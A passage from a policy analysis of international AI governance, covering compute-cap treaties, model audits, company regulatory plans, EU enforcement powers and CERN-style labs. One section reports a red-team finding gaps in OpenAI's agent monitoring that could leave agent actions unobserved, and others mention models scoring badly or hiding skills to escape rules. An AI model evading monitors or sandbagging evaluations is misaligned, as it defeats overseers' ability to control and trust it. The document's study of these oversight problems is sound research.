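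The drafts therefore also restrict research. The November text covers better methods for training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. A division of the CTB would sort this research into work that states must monitor and work they must ban. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, the division could track where they work, and some organisations would have auditors on their premises.

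Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they argue that limiting only compute would leave research open as a route to superintelligence. They add that sudden advances give little warning, which makes them more dangerous than steady ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

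The reply makes a good case that the cap won't last without some limit, but it does not show that officials could draw the limit well. A method that makes a medical model more efficient to train may do the same for a general one. A ban would also hamper AI safety research, which benefits from experiments on capable models. Scher and colleagues consider it too risky to rely on more powerful AI systems to make AI safe, since the first systems able to help might themselves be unsafe. The agreement allows exemptions for safety evaluations, though, including runs above 1e24 FLOP.

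Tracking researchers and data centres would also give governments powers they could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept this but consider the alternative worse, because without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

### Leaked secrets

Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks in the 2026 conference version of their paper. To limit this, the November text would have inspectors read code and data at the facility or through approved secure systems, and would forbid them to take data or storage devices away. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors.

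These rules prevent the theft of a hard drive more reliably than they prevent an expert from remembering an idea. The whitelist reduces that danger somewhat, because a run could use only methods that the CTB had already approved. But the training data and the many small choices that make a run succeed would remain valuable. A company outside the United States and China would also have to accept that the CTB sends everything it learns to the governments of its two largest competitors.

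Re-execution carries the same risk. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the inspected side and the verifier each supply computers they trust. Both sets of machines would repeat the declared work, and the two sides would cross-check the results and share them under confidential controls, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya presents the June 2026 working paper partly as a way to find out where specialists disagree.

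### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher also accepts that dangerous AI work may be hard to distinguish from harmless work. Scher and colleagues argue in the paper that leaders would find the costs acceptable if they took seriously the chance of around 10% that many experts give to AI causing human extinction. Leaders who think the danger is remote have little reason to let foreign inspectors approve their companies' training runs.

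Fear of the other side is a further obstacle. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This supports a joint halt, but it also makes a government reluctant to stop until it is sure that its rival has. The exit terms add to the commitment, because a state must give 12 months' notice and must remove its large chip clusters from its territory or disable them before leaving.

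MIRI answers that many policies lack support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. There is some sign of public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement did not commit them to supporting a particular agency or a veto over training runs.

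MIRI also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would start by renouncing certain uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and by tracking their own chips. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports every year and notify each other of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but it does not require either government to announce training runs. No one would have the power to refuse a run or order it to stop until the fourth stage, when the full agreement takes effect.

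## Which proposals would let an outside body audit models and block them?

Under MIRI's drafts, the technical staff would sometimes have to judge a model as well as count its compute. In other proposals, judging models is the outside body's main job. It would examine a model, its safeguards and the company developing it, and in stronger versions could keep the model off the market or stop further development. The most international of these proposals is a treaty that three researchers outlined in 2025. In mid-2026, the heads of three leading AI companies backed their own plans, all of which would put the United States in charge. The European Commission already has similar powers over the EU market.

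### Why a model is harder to rule on than a number

Auditors run evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. These tests can't settle on their own whether the model is too dangerous to release, because someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The dispute over declared compute was different because there was a true figure, even if inspectors could only estimate it.

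Tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model gives real help with a cyberattack once in every 10,000 attempts, an auditor who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If users made a million attempts a day once the model was released, about 100 would succeed each day. Small changes to a prompt's wording can also change a result considerably, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, and nobody can list every harmful use in advance. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe.

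Experts also disagree about what a result means. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology skills is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model can answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial would presumably take months, and a developer would not want to wait for it.

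Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove a model dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to provide evidence that it is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil accept that no developer can do this yet and suggest broader risk assessments in the meantime. While the tests are this weak, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose, so a treaty that doesn't assign the burden would leave most of the hard cases unresolved.

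### Is the tested model the one people use?

An audit is of little use if the developer then releases a different system. After the test, the developer may change the weights (the model's internal numbers), the filters that block dangerous requests, the standing instructions the model receives, or the tools it can use. Without its filters, a model may fail a test it previously passed, even if its weights haven't changed.

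The hashes that help to settle disputes over training runs could also tie a test result to a particular model:

1. Before testing, the auditor computes hashes of the weights, filters and instructions. It then signs the results together with those hashes, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed or attach them to another model.
2. After release, an inspector computes the hashes of the files on the computers that serve users and compares them with the signed ones.
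3. The inspector sends ordinary-looking requests to the public service and runs the same requests on the audited copy, to check that the service really uses those files.

The third step is the least reliable. Models usually generate text partly at random, and different chips round numbers differently, so answers from the same model will not always match. The inspector would have to compare many answers statistically and could miss a small change to the model. The inspector also can't tell from the signature whether the auditor chose good tests.

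A developer that sees the evaluators' questions can train its model to do well on them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission evaluates models, lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Updates are a more ordinary difficulty, because any change to the weights produces a new hash, and a strict rule would require a new audit each time. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. In a framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers publish new test results when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards. Somebody has to decide which changes are material, and the developer will know about them first. Anyone can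 also download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and an audit of the original would not cover the altered version.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in March 2025. Developers above a threshold of training compute would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

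Compute is used here only to determine which models need an audit. Thresholds in the reviewed proposals range from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP. A 5% disagreement over a declared compute figure would matter much less than under MIRI's cap, because crossing the threshold would lead to an audit rather than a ban.

Model audits vary greatly in depth. An auditor with black-box access can only query the model as a user would. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and fine-tune it. Fine-tuning helps reveal capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. Merlin Stein and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, would leave routine black-box tests to private auditors and reserve the most sensitive tests for public auditors with security clearances.

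The other two audits, of security and governance, could count against a developer even if its model passed every test. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safety training, so poor security can make a well-behaved model dangerous. A governance audit would examine how the company assesses risks and handles emergencies, and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear facilities, where its visitors read documents and interview employees about how they understand the risks. A developer could combine all this evidence in a safety case.

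The treaty would let the institutes, which are technical bodies, both determine when a pause is needed and order it. However, each institute belongs to a government that may have a favored domestic company to protect.

When the institutes disagree, the outcome depends on how many must support a pause. Suppose each of ten institutes has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model unacceptable. If their errors were independent and any one institute could order a pause, a safe model would have a 40% chance of being paused. If six had to agree, wrongful pauses would be very rare, but a government could protect a dangerous model from its own country if its institute and four others withheld support. Requiring unanimity would give the developer's home country a veto.

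The errors would not really be independent, because the institutes would share much of their evidence. Scholefield and colleagues expect the institutes to need to recognise each other's results, since an institute may get the deepest access only to models from its own jurisdiction. The American institute would then test an American model, and the other nine would vote based on its report. They could dispute its interpretation but could not repeat the most sensitive tests. One solution would be a short automatic pause whenever, say, three institutes asked for one, so that a mixed team could repeat the disputed tests under the host institute's security rules.

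China would also need a place in this arrangement. It has no official national institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese institutions that together do similar work. A treaty would have to specify which of them tests the models and which votes.

### The company leaders' plans

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants the United States to set up a standards body like the brokers' regulator FINRA, funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first share their most capable models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis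 hoped to see it working before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The standards body would choose which models to cover based on their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. Benchmark scores track capability more closely than compute does, but a developer could avoid the rules by making its model score badly. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which would give developers some reason to score well. He also wants the body to develop its own tests that developers have not seen.

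In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground a plane. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised by the government would test the models.

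Anthropic's more detailed framework is more cautious about the power to block. It applies to developers that train models with more than 1e25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It offers governments a range of options. In one, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. These violations include an evaluation the developer never carried out, an evaluator who was not independent or had too little access, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. In another option, which a government could combine with the first, the agency would have to ask a court to impose the penalty.

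If a government chose both, the evaluator would make the technical finding, the agency would identify the violation and a judge would issue the order. This division protects companies from an arbitrary official, but it makes the evaluator's opinion decisive. The agency could do little about an evaluator it thought far too lenient if that evaluator was independent and qualified and had enough time. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The agency could seek a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, but would restrict a model already in use only in extreme cases.

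Under the domestic part of OpenAI's two-part plan, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. OpenAI states that CAISI should recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

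Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum in a *Financial Times* article of 1 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), it would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman named the IAEA as one model for the forum. The two are alike in one respect, since both could withdraw what they supply. Losing access would matter less to a country with strong AI models of its own.

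| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | OpenAI and Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A standards body with federal oversight | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | CAISI, for American releases |
| Which models | Those above set benchmark scores | Those of large developers that train above 1e25 FLOP | The most capable |
| If the result is bad | No release in the US market, once the tests are mandatory | The government can block or deter release, perhaps through a court | The developer decides and publishes its reasons |
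| Role of other countries | Adopt shared standards that grow out of the American ones | Join a coalition of democracies with compatible rules | Join a US-led forum and follow its rules to get access |

In *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) writes that all three leaders want a single body that can restrict access to models it judges too dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint does not fit that description because it explicitly denies its evaluator the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as the sharpest difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic plans. It adds that most of what OpenAI's regime would need does not exist yet.

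Some critics find the plans too strict, and others find them too weak. The technology investor David Sacks argues that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). OpenAI's deadline would prevent the queues by letting some models be released untested. An underfunded CAISI could repeatedly miss the deadline, and a government that disliked the testing could bring this about by keeping CAISI's budget small. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 governments accept the companies' offer of common standards only if governments and civil society help set the standards and they are enforceable.

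### What the American-led plans expect of other countries

None of these bodies would be an international agency whose members share the decision. Under Hassabis's plan, the rules could apply to a model from any country, open or closed. A French company would need to pass an American test to sell in the United States, but France would have no seat on the body unless a later agreement gave it one. He hopes other countries will reach a consensus on managing the most serious risks, with the American effort as a starting point.

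Amodei has a more definite plan for other countries, in which democracies would form a coalition, share chips and chipmaking equipment within it and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their rules on dangerous models so that companies faced compatible standards, but each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. A finding by the British regulator would therefore not bind the American one. Less like-minded countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. In the meantime, China would be a target of the chip restrictions, which gives it little reason to open its models to the coalition's auditors.

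OpenAI's statements about China differ. In May 2026 the company supported a US-led global body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The blueprint of 2 June instead calls for cooperation among democratic nations. It suggests that the network of safety institutes could eventually help governments check whether others apply agreed safeguards.

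Other countries have a recent reason to worry about American control. SiliconANGLE reports that in June 2026 a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A forum that offered access in return for good behaviour would depend on the US government not cutting off that access for its own reasons.

### A pause that others can verify

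All these plans mainly concern the release of a finished model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) considers a pause in development itself. The company worries about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. It says this has not happened yet but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. A pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. If that were possible, Anthropic expects it would pause too. It argues that a single company could stop immediately, but that doing so alone would mostly change who is in the lead.

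The article says that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for lifting it, and an adjudicator, but does not propose who should adjudicate. The trigger would be particularly hard to agree on. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Either figure would be hard to use as a trigger, because the company warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and a rival government could not check the numbers without access to Anthropic's records. An adjudicator would need a measure that several companies could report in the same way and an outsider could reproduce.

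Once a pause began, the adjudicator would have to establish that no large training run was under way, a task that again resembles compute verification. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued training could take the lead. Declaring the pause over would require another judgement about models, such as whether safety research had caught up.

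### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's powers over AI models are the closest existing equivalent to these proposals. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, and have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

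To evaluate a model under the regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can appoint independent experts after considering their ties to the company and any contracts with it or other AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert if it believes the expert isn't independent.

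The Commission can gather the evidence, decide whether a company broke the rules and issue the order, without a vote by the company's home government. It must give the company at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before imposing a fine. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the company appears, on first examination, to have broken the rules.

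The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues with companies. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The procedure closely resembles the one in EU competition law, where companies often prefer to change their conduct before the Commission rules against them.

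A global agency could not simply copy this arrangement. EU states have long let the Commission make binding decisions about companies, subject to review by a common court, and companies accept those decisions because they want to sell to Europeans. The Commission can keep an American model out of the EU, but it has no comparable power over a developer that chooses not to sell there, and a ban on release would not stop the developer from training a more powerful model in Texas.

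Lawyers also dispute how far the Commission's powers reach before release. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts a company's internal tests beyond the Commission's reach. The opposing argument is that an evaluation that started only on release day would come too late to prevent harm from a dangerous model. If the narrow reading is right, the Commission could not examine a model that a company used only internally. The Anthropic framework treats such use as a source of risk that developers should report on, and OpenAI wants outside assessors to prioritize it.

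### Three weeks inside OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outside researchers tested the system that OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. One worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the other for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it. OpenAI gave them unusually deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read the company's code, internal documents and the instructions given to the monitor, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

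*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the red team found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. The monitoring system covered 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For agents that used the company's stronger models through another internal route, estimated coverage was roughly 75% to 94%, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

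An auditor who could only question the model would probably have found none of this, because the weaknesses were in the software around it. The review supports the case for auditing a company's safeguards as well as its models. It also shows that even deep access may not give a precise answer. If a treaty required monitoring of at least 90% of such traffic, the agency could not tell from a range of 75% to 94% whether the company complied. An inspector has the same problem when the range of a compute estimate includes the cap.

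Speed was another limitation. The review covered the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The public account appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI received the full findings in a 61-page internal report. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR called the exercise a pilot of deep access and did not intend it to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

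OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes. METR could do so only if OpenAI gave it access again, whereas an agency with the Commission's powers could demand access.

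## What would a CERN-like body rule on?

Several proposals call for states to build advanced AI together in a joint laboratory modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Unlike an outside auditor, the states would have full access to the laboratory's AI models from the start. The laboratory would decide what its own staff build and who may use it. It would have no authority over anyone else's training runs unless its founders also gave it that power, and the proposals differ on whether they should.

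### What CERN's council decides

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) puts a council in charge, in which each member state has one vote. The council sets scientific policy, approves research programmes, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. Most decisions need a simple majority, but every member must agree before a new one can join.

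Article II of the CERN convention confines the organisation to running its own laboratories and organising cooperation in research. Cooperation can include training scientists and advising other institutes, but the convention does not let CERN inspect an institute or stop its experiments. Article III lets a member withhold any information whose release it considers contrary to its security interests. A treaty capping training compute could hardly work with that clause, because a state accused of exceeding the cap could use it to keep its logs secret.

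The council makes one kind of compliance decision. By a vote of two-thirds of all members, it can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations under the convention. Disputes between members about the convention go to the International Court of Justice if the council cannot settle them and the states do not choose another method. These rules cover duties within the shared project. Even if CERN trained AI models, the state in the example would have no duty to report its run of 9.2e23 FLOP to CERN, so its rival would have no breach to complain about.

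### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

In July 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does (The Next Web, 2024). The most detailed design is in *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It describes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI whose members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada.

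A board of government representatives would choose the institution's head and approve major decisions on scaling up programmes and releasing models. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one auditing whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other its safety rules. Management would make day-to-day decisions, partly so that governments could not steer money to their own industries.

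The main safety decision would be how to release each model. The institution would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to selected firms. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let users access them only by sending requests. The representatives would therefore rule only on whether the institution's own models are safe enough, and would have no power over a private company that released an equally dangerous model.

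The European Commission could act under its AI Act powers. But Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest giving the Commission a board seat with a tie-breaking vote. If the members split evenly over a release, the Commission could cast the deciding vote in favour and later have to judge whether that release broke the AI Act.

On 2 December 2026 in Paris, seven European countries launched a smaller laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, with the Commission's support, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), which AI agents wrote from a FrenchWeb report. The article describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, with 100 million GPU hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running all year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*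 describes a public-private venture that should start work in the second quarter of 2027 and reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. These research and industrial aims do not include supervising other developers.

Critics of the Commission's approach mostly want a bigger laboratory. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN and calls for a single pan-European research centre. Such a centre would give Europe more capacity to build models, but no new authority over models built elsewhere.

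### Two laboratories and a separate monitor

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) assigns research and supervision to different organisations. Its proposed AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and the ITER fusion experiment, would bring together researchers, engineers and computing power to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. The project would access advanced models through agreements with the companies that own them. A company that disliked the project's findings could presumably decline to renew its agreement.

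The second proposed laboratory, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would build or buy advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them, though the most useful systems may also be the most dangerous to share. It could offer access only to states that accept stricter regulation. This would give it some influence over AI development elsewhere, but no power to forbid it.

Neither laboratory would judge whether others were following the rules. A third body, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. But Ho and colleagues write that institutions could combine several functions, and that the Collaborative's own AI might help monitor compliance with regulations.

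### A laboratory with a monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that MAGIC be the only institution in the world that could legally develop advanced AI. They suggest a limit of 1e24 FLOP for everyone else, the same as the cap in the example. MAGIC would start with GPT-4-level models, which Belfield puts at 2e25 FLOP, or 20 times that limit. It would try to build equally capable models that are provably safe, and would move on to stronger ones only if it succeeded.

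Member states, rather than MAGIC itself, would detect breaches of the ban. They would require cloud providers to block large training runs and would verify each other's enforcement. They would also track chips and restrict exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud providers already track the size of their customers' jobs.

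That may be enough to catch a company that rents 50,000 chips for three months. It would not resolve the disputed declaration, because a provider's billing records show chips and hours but not utilisation. If the state owned the site, there might be no independent provider to ask, and the rival would then have to rely on mutual verification between governments. The proposal does not explain how the governments would settle a disagreement.

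*Taking control* (2023) describes the same consortium but adds the task of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI. The only lawful developer would then also help enforce the law against everyone else.

### Belfield's allied project

Belfield considers CERN a poor model for frontier AI because particle physics has few military uses. The paper instead compares its proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies to the F-35 fighter jet programme. The US government would probably make the main decisions after informing or consulting the others. Allies could object or leave but would have no formal vote. China would not be a member.

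The project would start with one large training run and grow if it went well. Participating countries would then get access to the model, either through a central service or through licensed organisations that held copies of the weights. Someone would have to check that these organisations did not pass the weights on or fine-tune the model to do dangerous things. Belfield suggests that the International AI Agency, which would also monitor national regulation, could oversee the project and its licensees.

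Other developers would not face a ban, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips first to the project, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private companies could join the project, build on its models, or train smaller ones on older chips it no longer needed. Restricting chip sales avoids the need to prove how much compute a particular training run used, but it depends on knowing where the chips are. A company could also make up for slower chips by using more of them, so the restriction would weaken as old chips accumulated.

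In discussing chip controls, Belfield also describes hardware that starts a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. If the project's own computers had this hardware, each ally could veto any large run, which would give it more power than a right to be consulted. The United States might not accept that in a project it leads.

| Proposal | What the laboratory decides | Developers outside it | Who looks for breaches by outsiders |
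|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Its own research and releases | Left alone | Existing regulators |
| Ho and colleagues, AI Safety Project | Its own research | Left alone | A separate governance organisation, if states want one |
| Ho and colleagues, Frontier AI Collaborative | What it builds or buys, and who gets access | Left alone | The same separate organisation |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | All advanced development | Banned above the threshold | Member states, through cloud providers and checks on each other |
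| *Taking control* | All advanced development | Banned above the threshold | The consortium has a role |
| Belfield | Its own training runs and who may hold its models | Allowed, with less access to new chips; holders of its models need a licence | The International AI Agency and a chip registry |

### Could the laboratory help an inspectorate?

Even without power over others, a joint laboratory could give inspectors experience they lack with training runs whose details are already known. It could run 1,024 chips for a day at a time, at 35% utilisation on some days and 40% on others, and ask inspectors to tell the two apart from power and network readings. Forty such trials would take about 980,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the European laboratory's planned yearly total. The inspectors would then know how often their method gives the wrong answer, which would be more convincing in a dispute than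 an estimated margin of error.

Tests of models need the same kind of check. The laboratory could train some models to hide a dangerous skill and see whether auditors find it. If the auditors missed it in three models out of ten, their finding nothing in a company's model would be only modest reassurance. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop many evaluations by querying a model from outside, so the laboratory would not always need the weights of the companies' newest systems.

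It could also supply the computing power for re-execution. The figures below assume that its chips are H100s and that a larger run reaches 40% utilisation.

| Work to repeat | Chip-hours | Share of 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole disputed run | 737,000 | 0.7% |
| A run of 1e26 FLOP | 70 million | 70% |
| A 2% sample of that larger run | 1.4 million | 1.4% |

A laboratory of this size could therefore repeat the disputed run in full, but for frontier runs it would have to rely on samples. It would need suitable chips and reproducible software, and the inspectorate would need a guaranteed share of its computing time. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest renting out spare capacity, but a dispute might arise when there is none.

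Training inspectors is the easiest of these jobs to arrange. CERN's convention already covers advanced training for researchers and advice to other research institutions, so a similar convention would probably allow inspector training without a second mandate. Inspectors who had dealt with failed runs and corrupted checkpoints would be better at recognising an honest mistake in someone else's records.

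### Can a developer also be the judge?

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the US government, made the case for combining research and inspection in one body. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the most dangerous nuclear activities, and argued that inspectors would fall behind unless their own organisation did advanced research. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the UN. The report's argument applies at least as well to AI, where methods change within months and an inspector who has only read about them could easily overlook something.

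The US Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress that it was too close to the industry, and in 1974 Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate commission. A CERN-like AI laboratory would have a more direct conflict, because it would be judging its competitors.

Refereed delegation could remove much of this problem in disputes about compute. The laboratory could repeat the run as the second party in place of the rival state, and a referee would recompute only the first step on which the two parties disagreed. If the laboratory had reported a false result to hurt a competitor, the referee would rule against it. The state would still have to let a competing developer run its code and data, so it would be safer to do the work in a neutral data centre, with the laboratory providing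 only engineers and software.

No similar procedure exists for deciding whether a model is safe enough, because experts can honestly disagree without either side having made an error that a referee could find. A laboratory that wrote the tests might also unintentionally favour its own models, since its researchers would tend to test for the dangers they had already worked on. Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments so that safety researchers could stay at AI companies while working for the AI Safety Project. That makes sense for research, but they should not help judge their employer's model or a competitor's. The laboratory could publish test methods and leave a separate inspectorate to choose among them, apply them and report the results.

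Conflicts of interest can remain even when the institutions are separate. In Belfield's plan, the countries that control chip exports would probably also run the allied project. If they decided that another state had failed its regulatory duties, they could withhold its chips and sell them to their own project instead. The International AI Agency's findings would be more credible if its staff had no part in the project, but the governments acting on those findings would still gain from a finding against another state.

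MAGIC would have no lawful competitors, so the hardest question would be who judges it. Hausenloy and colleagues say that an auditor like the IAEA could complement MAGIC, but they do not include one in their design. Such an auditor would have trouble finding staff, because almost everyone with recent experience of building advanced models would work at MAGIC or have left it. The proposal would make those people sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by prison, and would forbid them to join similar AI projects after leaving. The founding treaty would therefore have to allow them to speak to the auditor and work for it.

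## Who would do the technical work, and who would pay for it?

MAGIC would employ almost everyone able to audit it, and any other AI agency would have a milder form of the same problem because it would have to hire from the companies it inspects. MIRI's September draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of compute. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. An inspector must know enough to notice when someone's account of a frontier training run is false, but doesn't have to be able to lead one.

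### Where the inspectors would come from

The IAEA mostly uses its own employees. According to the IAEA, about 870 people from nearly 100 countries work in its Department of Safeguards, and about 275 of them regularly go out on inspections. (The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* lists 800 inspectors, which is probably the whole department.) In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days on 3,136 field verifications. If the 275 regular inspectors did all of this work, they averaged about 52 days each on site.

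For each inspector, the department employs about two other people to do work such as analysing samples and satellite images and maintaining equipment. An AI agency might need a larger share of analysts, because power meters and network taps would produce readings all year round. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that inspectors who work for an institution use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They also argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

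The September draft would give the ISIA its own inspectors, but both the inspected state and the accusing state would have to approve everyone on a challenge inspection team. The agency would keep lists of people approved in advance. The approval rule protects both sides from a biased inspector, but it also shrinks an already small pool of qualified people. If the agency had 30 people who could judge training code, and each state independently rejected a third of them, about 13 would remain.

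The ISIA's Research Controls division, which decides what research to ban, would be less independent than the others because every member state would send a representative to it. A representative whose country led in some technique would have a reason to keep it legal, and the others would have a reason to ban it.

Governments can also lend experts for a limited task. When the IAEA revised its method for planning inspections, specialists from the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States and Russia, helped it estimate how long a state would need to process enough material for a bomb at a secret facility (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). The IAEA's own staff apply the method to each state, and several levels of management review the result.

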